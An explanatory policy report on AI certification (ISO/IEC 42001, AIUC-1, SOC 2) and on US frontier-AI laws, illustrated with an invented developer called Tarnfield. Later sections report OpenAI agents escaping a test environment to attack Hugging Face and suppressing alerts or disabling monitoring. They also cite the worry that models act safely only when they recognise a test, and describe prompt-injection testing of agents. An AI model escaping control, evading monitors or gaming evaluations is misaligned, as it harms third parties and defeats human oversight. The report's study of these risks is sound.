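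According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before these AI rules existed. ANAB accredited Sensiba the following May. Some firms still have no accreditation for this standard. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes the firm's certification process in detail but warns that any certificate it issues for now would be unaccredited.

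An independent guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditor judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2, the auditor checks that the company does what its documents describe, working mainly from a list of the controls the company has chosen to apply. People at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. During that time, auditors make surveillance visits. They always review how the company checks and corrects its own work, and they pay special attention to AI systems added since stage 2.

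A certificate may cover only part of a company. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. OpenAI says a different kind of certificate, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, covers its programming interface and two versions of ChatGPT for businesses and universities. All three are services for customers, unlike the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

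### A certified developer has an incident

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer, obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March for the development and operation of its business products. In September it puts a new model into those products, and in November someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

The auditor had visited in March, interviewed managers and read a sample of risk assessments for older models. The auditor also confirmed that Tarnfield monitored its products and had a plan for incidents. But the new model did not exist yet, so nobody had tested how well it could hack or whether Tarnfield's filters would stop a determined user. The auditor had to decide whether Tarnfield had a reasoned process for setting its threshold for dangerous hacking, but had no duty to decide whether the threshold was sensible.

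The break-in does not cancel the certificate. The certifier can carry out a special audit after an AI incident, and it may also expect Tarnfield to report major changes. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certifier AACI, describes one such rule. The holder reports the change, and the certifier reviews it and can narrow or extend the certificate's scope.

The outcome would depend mostly on Tarnfield's conduct. If its staff assessed the hacking risk in September, wrongly judged it to be low and then handled the incident as planned, the certifier might ask for a better risk assessment and leave the certificate in place. If managers skipped the assessment to meet a launch date, that would be a serious failure of the management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for suspension in serious or persistent cases, and withdrawal normally follows only if the company does not fix the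 problem in time. Tarnfield could therefore keep its certificate by repairing its procedures while still selling the same model, which the certifier has no power to recall.

There is a reasonable case for not withdrawing a company's certificate after every accident. A careful company can still have one, and automatic withdrawal would give companies a reason to hide accidents. But a hospital that took the certificate as an assurance about the model would still have been misled.

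### AIUC-1 and the tests behind it

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what customers use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup led by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, launched it in July 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes four steps to certification, which take most organizations four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and technical safeguards, then helps the company close them. Next, it tests the agent with attacks modeled on real threats, trying to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). Finally, an accredited auditor, such as Schellman, reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate.

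The amount of testing varies. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of the AI platform aIQ Capture. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks on ElevenLabs' voice agents. According to Fieldguide, AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter and requires a new certification every year to keep up with changes to the agents.

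These tests suit ordinary business risks better than catastrophic ones. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarizes the controls as requiring companies to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. The option to document presumably helps companies that build on someone else's model and can only describe their supplier's safeguards. But a document would be weak evidence of the model developer's own safeguards. For this reason, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, advises customers to look closely at the tests in the safety and society areas.

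Zeltser also found that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. A customer needs to know which model version, tools and data the audit covered. The certificate records only the annual audit, so Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results too.

### Insurance as a reason to test honestly

AIUC also sells insurance against harm that agents cause, priced by how safe the agent appears. Fortune (2025) reported that a policy might pay out if a sales agent exposed customers' personal details or a financial assistant misquoted tax information. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the maximum cover at $50 million. ElevenLabs was the first company to get a policy backed by the certificate.

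This arrangement is attractive because an insurer loses money if it certifies a bad agent, while an ordinary auditor mostly risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Lower premiums also give the agent's maker a reason to fix problems that a customer would never notice.

Critics see a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get accreditation from a separate body. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that issued them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. But according to Coverager, AIUC says other insurers back its policies. If they pay most of the claims, AIUC has less reason to be strict, although those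 insurers have more reason to check its work.

Insurance is weaker protection against a catastrophe, because an insurer whose loss is capped at $50 million has no direct financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion.

### The pairing with SOC 2

Many technology companies already have a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service provider's controls, such as those for security. A "Type II" report covers whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, so it is more informative than a check on a single day. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria, which do not cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection.

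On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would pair SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. They call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The program is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until mid-January.

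Desai, whose firm audits for AIUC-1, called the pairing a promising step. But the worry about lenient assessors also applies to SOC 2. Accountants told the Journal of Accountancy that a push for high-volume work, with promises of "fast and easy" reports, could reduce quality and objectivity.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organization manages AI | A particular agent and the controls around it | A service provider's controls |
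| Who examines it | A certification body | AIUC tests; an auditor it has accredited reviews evidence | An accounting firm |
| What the company gets | A three-year certificate | A one-year certificate | A report on a stated period |
| Checks in between | Surveillance visits | Technical tests every quarter | None required until the next report |
| Main gap for frontier safety | No test of a model's capabilities | Few demands on catastrophic misuse | No agent-specific risks |

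### Who holds them, and why customers ask

Bologa lists Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic makes its certificate available online. Records on OpenAI conflict. Efros, a compliance tracker, found no such certificate as of May 2026, while StackPosture, another tracker, marked one as verified on 10 June. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI obtained it around then. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the September accord but are not on Bologa's list, which may be incomplete.

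OpenAI also holds several certificates for security and privacy, along with a SOC 2 Type II report that customers can read under a confidentiality agreement. The AIUC-1 holders KPMG and ElevenLabs sell AI products for businesses and do not train frontier models. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the frontier developer Anthropic, invested in AIUC. Anthropic would need to disclose that investment if it sought an AIUC-1 certificate.

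Demand comes mainly from business customers. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) reports that large companies and regulated clients now ask suppliers for outside proof that they govern and monitor their AI. Bright Defense sells compliance services and benefits from this trend, but its explanation is plausible, because a bank cannot send inspectors to every AI supplier and a certificate lets many customers rely on one audit. Bologa adds that governments have been slow to provide an alternative. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption of compliance with EU law that a harmonised standard can.

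### Certifying a frontier model

A certificate that a frontier model stays below some limit on dangerous abilities would be hard to trust, for three reasons.

Developers change their models often, and even AIUC's quarterly tests leave up to three months in which a developer can add a tool or replace the model. A first certification can also take two months. If renewals took as long, a developer that released a new version every two months might receive each certificate just as it became outdated. Renewals could be faster, though, since much of the time in a first certification goes into fixing gaps.

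Tests can also miss abilities. A model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, more time or different software, so it is easier for a certifier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Even thousands of tests can miss rare failures. If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all of 5,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^5000, which is still 5% when p is about 0.0006. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in 1,700 conversations. ElevenLabs' technology runs more than three million agents, and if each had a single conversation, that rate would mean about 1,800 failures. An insurer can put a price on 1,800 misquoted refund policies, but even one successful request for help with a biological weapon could be too many.

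The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research raised the problem that a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Such a model could pass every quarter.

Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate can be limited in purpose and duration. It could cover one version of Tarnfield's customer service assistant, with named tools and filters, for three months or until Tarnfield changes any of them, after which the certifier would repeat the tests. AIUC-1 already works partly this way, and the reply is convincing for a product with a narrow job.

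It is less convincing for a frontier model that millions of people can use for almost anything. A certifier could still usefully attest that certain filters blocked certain attacks on a certain date, but the certificate would not cover stolen copies or versions that only staff use. Repeating the tests deals with changes to the model, but it does not help if the tests lack the right tools or the model recognizes them each time. A certifier would then need evidence from outside the tests, such as the training and monitoring records and model internals that OpenAI is opening to its embedded assessors.

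## Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its content. The state does not approve the framework. A company that departs from its published procedure breaks the law, even if no harm follows.

Suppose Tarnfield's framework promises that specialists will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but managers skip the tests to meet a launch date. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a prosecutor would have had to show that the promise was deceptive. Now skipping the tests breaks the law, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The state would have a much weaker case if the framework had promised tests only "where appropriate".

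### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and follow the rules on whistleblowers and false statements. Only large developers need a framework. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the clause on civil penalties also mentions only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that breach their duties.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

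A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds and testing models against them
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
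- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry out these procedures
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The law requires a developer to define thresholds but does not specify how dangerous a model may be before it crosses one. The developer must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could perhaps comply by writing that it seldom uses them. It can change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a weaker rule could apply for a month before the public learns of it.

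SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, which may not be its best-known document. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, so a promise in its Preparedness Framework or a blog post may not bind the company under this part of the law unless the Frontier Governance Framework repeats or refers to it.

A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. A model used only inside the company needs no public report, but the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary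 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count as incidents if they cause death or injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

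Since SB 53 requires no audit, the state depends heavily on insiders to learn of violations. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

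But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed Tarnfield's skipped tests would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies.

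SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but it covers claims made outside the framework. If Tarnfield's chief executive told a reporter that staff watched every dangerous experiment, knowing they did not, the state could act even if the framework never mentioned monitoring.

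Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The statute does not set out how to count violations, and it does not give the state a specific power to block a release.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now resembles California's law. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) described as requiring reasonable safeguards and telling companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, complaining of broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright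 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act contains no whistleblower protections, and it charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them. Legislators also lowered the civil fines they had first proposed.

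The most important difference may be the regulator. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the law firm Davis Polk says the office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce parts of it. The office can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so New York might be able to make the duties more exact without passing another law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power over the content of frameworks.

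### Legal action over promises without an AI law

Consumer-protection law offered an indirect way to enforce companies' promises before SB 53, and it still does. A deception case is easiest to make when a company has made a false claim about the present, such as "we monitor every test". It is harder to make over a promise about the future, because the company may have been sincere and changed its mind later.

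Broad claims are harder still. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the privacy group EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI, whose stated aims included "safe and beneficial" AI. A court would struggle to decide what factual claim OpenAI was making with that phrase.

States can also bring such cases. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also for negligence, fraud and public nuisance, among other claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for.

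The main federal securities anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of their securities. If Tarnfield told investors that it followed its framework while managers were ignoring it, and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders might be able to sue. They would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. People harmed by the model would have no claim under this rule unless they had also bought or sold the shares. SB 53 covers different losses, since it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

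SB 53 makes the state's task simpler because the Attorney General only has to show that Tarnfield failed to do what its framework said, not that its promise was insincere or likely to mislead anyone.

### Whether the fine deters

A company that cared only about money would gain from breaking its framework whenever

B > p × F

where B is the benefit of the breach, p is the chance that the state detects and proves it, and F is the fine. A breach might bring an earlier release or save the cost of safeguards. The table applies this to the largest fine under SB 53 and two sizes of company. It assumes, purely for illustration, that the breach is worth 1% of a year's revenue and that the chance of a penalty is 10%.

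| | $500 million in revenue | $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Time the company takes to earn that sum | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| Benefit of the breach | $5 million | $200 million |
| Expected fine for one violation | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Violations needed for the expected fine to match the benefit | 50 | 2,000 |

The fine is too small in both cases, and better detection alone would not fix this. Even if the state caught every breach, it would need to prove five violations by the smaller company, or 200 by the larger one, to cancel the benefit. The benefit might be much smaller than 1% of revenue, but it could easily exceed $1 million. OpenAI said its stricter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California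 after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Fines are only part of what a company risks. Customers may leave, employees may quit and other people may sue. If R is the reputational cost and L the cost of litigation, the company gains only if

B > p × (F + R + L)

On the same assumptions, the three costs together would have to reach 10% of a year's revenue to deter the breach, which is $50 million for the smaller company and $2 billion for the larger. They could reach that level after a serious accident. But a skipped test that leads to no accident may cost a company little, even if the public learns of it.

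These other costs also raise the value of detection. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% adds only $100,000 to the expected fine for one violation. If discovery would also cost the company $1 billion in lost business and lawsuits, the same increase adds another $100 million. SB 53 could therefore deter more than its fine alone would, because it gives outsiders a written standard and makes a company keep the records it redacts. A court's finding that a developer broke its framework might also help customers or investors who sue the developer.

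The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Directors may refuse to approve a deliberate violation however small the fine, and staff can object more forcefully to an illegal act than to a broken pledge. Still, lawmakers could have chosen a penalty that grew with the size of the developer, as the European Union's can. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), SB 53 left out the annual audits and the penalties set as a share of computing costs that were in SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. For a training run that cost $1 billion, a penalty of even 1% would be ten times SB 53's maximum.

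### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. In July, about 700 of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state argues that unsafe experiments endanger everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the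 Unfair Competition Law.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's promises to the public. Bonta alleges that the company said it tested dangerous models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A similar failure would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

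OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California says in its complaint that OpenAI gave investigators mainly public information and redacted messages. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a likely Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers appeared at about the same time.

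SB 53's incident rules were little help here. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The threshold seems badly chosen for such incidents, because a state that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to hear about escapes that do limited damage. Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill instead.

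The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta is seeking restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but there could be many violations. The suit names two defendants, so the penalties for 200 violations would equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. A court might count far fewer, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

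Boone reports that Bonta's suit also cites OpenAI's own October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude from this that they should publish less, although the gap between 80 incidents and 27 shows that silence is risky too. Confidential reports to the state would partly solve this problem, but only if the law covered more incidents. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary of the incident reports it has reviewed.

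Victims of an attack can't sue for SB 53's penalties. The law leaves their existing rights in place, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to bring another kind of claim, such as negligence.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California for a stronger law that would require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models, along with tighter cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who suspects that such rules would also help OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors. Even if they would, the request addresses a real gap, since SB 53 does not set minimum safeguards for training.

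### Exact promises and vague ones

Supporters of SB 53 think lawmakers know too little about frontier AI to prescribe safeguards. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices and requiring them to disclose information that can guide later laws. Since working on the report, some contributors have joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not fully independent.

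John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws that make developers implement and publish frameworks, and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California and New York.

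Singer and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to AI policy to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent checks. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims, but they also think California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

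Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company promises. The group argues that a developer could say it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, or could drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The first claim is slightly too strong. The Attorney General could challenge a framework that ignored one of the ten topics, because a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document". A framework that covered every topic in a few empty sentences would be much harder to challenge.

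A law that binds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely. Suppose Tarnfield's framework promises that staff can stop a model within 35 seconds, as OpenAI says it can. If a stop takes 40 seconds, Tarnfield has broken the law. A rival that promised to act "promptly" could take five minutes and still argue that it had complied. SB 53 doesn't reward the stricter promise, so Tarnfield's lawyers will probably recommend the rival's wording.

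It is uncertain whether companies have responded this way. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were already vague in 2025, before SB 53 applied. Anthropic made its promises more conditional within two months of the law taking effect, but it gave competition as the reason. A better test would be to count how many precise commitments from each company's earlier voluntary framework remain in the one it published under SB 53.

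Publishing frameworks puts some pressure on companies to be specific. Customers and researchers can compare them, and the ban on misleading statements makes it risky to advertise a weak framework as strict. But a company's judgment that a model is safe enough to release is the hardest thing to express as an exact promise, so SB 53 is likely to work better against missed deadlines and skipped tests than against a bad decision that followed the written procedure.

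Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let agencies turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards. Companies would then have less reason to write vague frameworks, because they could no longer shrink their legal duties by promising less. But this would also bring back the dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe, since officials would have to decide which safeguards work. New York's new office could have to make that decision first, if it uses its rulemaking power to specify what a framework must contain.

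## Laws and bills that require outside audits

Illinois has the first US law requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and its audit rule takes effect on 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer obeyed the act and followed its own safety framework, but will not judge whether its models are safe. The main bill in Congress would go further by having government-licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough. It would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules.

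### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois legislators took most of SB 315 from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but its opposition evidently had little influence on Illinois Republicans.

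The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It defines these developers as SB 53 does, including the threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, so Tarnfield, the invented developer, qualifies. Tarnfield's duty under Illinois law to have a framework starts on that day too, so its first auditor may have only a short period to examine. A company that grows into the category later gets 90 days to hire an auditor. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

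Tarnfield chooses and pays the auditor, who doesn't need a state license. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so auditors will have to borrow standards from other fields. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of independent candidates who know both auditing and AI safety.

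Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". An auditor who owned shares in Tarnfield would break the rule, but it is less clear whether a firm could sell Tarnfield advice on its controls and then audit them. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, but the act does not explicitly ban all such conflicts.

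The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks. The auditor checks whether Tarnfield has a framework on the ten required topics and follows it, publishes reports on new models, sends the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoids misleading statements. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them, although law firms tend to describe the audit as covering the whole act. An auditor who examines how Tarnfield's framework handles incidents might still find one that the company never reported.

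Tarnfield must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but leave the auditor with less evidence to show anyone who later questions the findings.

The lead auditor signs the report, which must state whether Tarnfield has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

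Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarnfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The redaction rules are much like SB 53's. If officials ask to see the report, Tarnfield can give them a redacted version too. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

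The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include having no audit, failing to publish the report and departing from the framework. Victims cannot sue under the act.

### What a clean report would mean

A developer can get a clean report under this law even if its model is unsafe. Suppose Tarnfield sets its threshold for biological weapons far too high, then tests its new model as promised. If the model falls below the threshold, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the model would help an amateur make a weapon. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, expects AI audits to involve judgments about whether models are safe and whether safeguards work. A good auditor may well comment on both, but the act requires findings only on compliance and controls.

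Tarnfield does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations, and a bad report does not give the state power to stop a release. But the report gives the Attorney General a starting point for an investigation, which SB 53 does not. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

Audits also give companies another reason to write vague frameworks, because an auditor can catch a breach of an exact promise more easily.

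The larger fines for repeat violations do little to change the incentives. Suppose the audit raises the chance that the state detects and proves a breach from 10% to 50%. For a company facing the $3 million maximum, the expected fine is then $1.5 million. If a breach is worth 1% of a year's revenue, as in the earlier calculation for SB 53, a company with $500 million in revenue gains $5 million and one with $20 billion gains $200 million. A company that refused to hire an auditor might be fined $1 million the first time, if a court counted the refusal as one violation, and a thorough audit could cost more. Lawsuits and lost customers would have to provide most of the deterrence.

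### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its part on frontier models would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

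The sponsors turned this part into a separate bill in July, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), would set up two kinds of outside check.

One of the bill's requirements is a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the Illinois act's. It applies to developers that, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor doesn't need a license. The bill is stronger than the Illinois act in some respects. It gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents, and it counts each day of a violation separately, so a developer that went a year without an audit could owe $365 million.

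The other check applies only to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. They must hire a licensed IVO to assess them continuously and report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it thinks the plan is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

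IVOs would have a difficult standard to apply. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below

$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5%

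An IVO would therefore have to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk, which passes, from a 1-in-100 risk, which fails. That would be hard, because nobody has data on how often AI causes catastrophes. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving varied widely even though it had data. The definition also lets benefits to a company and its customers outweigh dangers to people who don't use AI.

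The bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. This shield may be needed to persuade anyone to become an IVO, but it means most of the pressure to be strict has to come from the licensing official.

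Two other provisions address weaknesses of the state laws. Within 180 days of enactment, an under secretary of commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could limit how vague the frameworks are. Developers would also have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 and the Illinois act count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the bill's test.

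The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which the developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. Anyone who broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators would also face up to ten years in prison. The bill would make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might therefore have ruled out the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June, depending on the reason officials gave for them.

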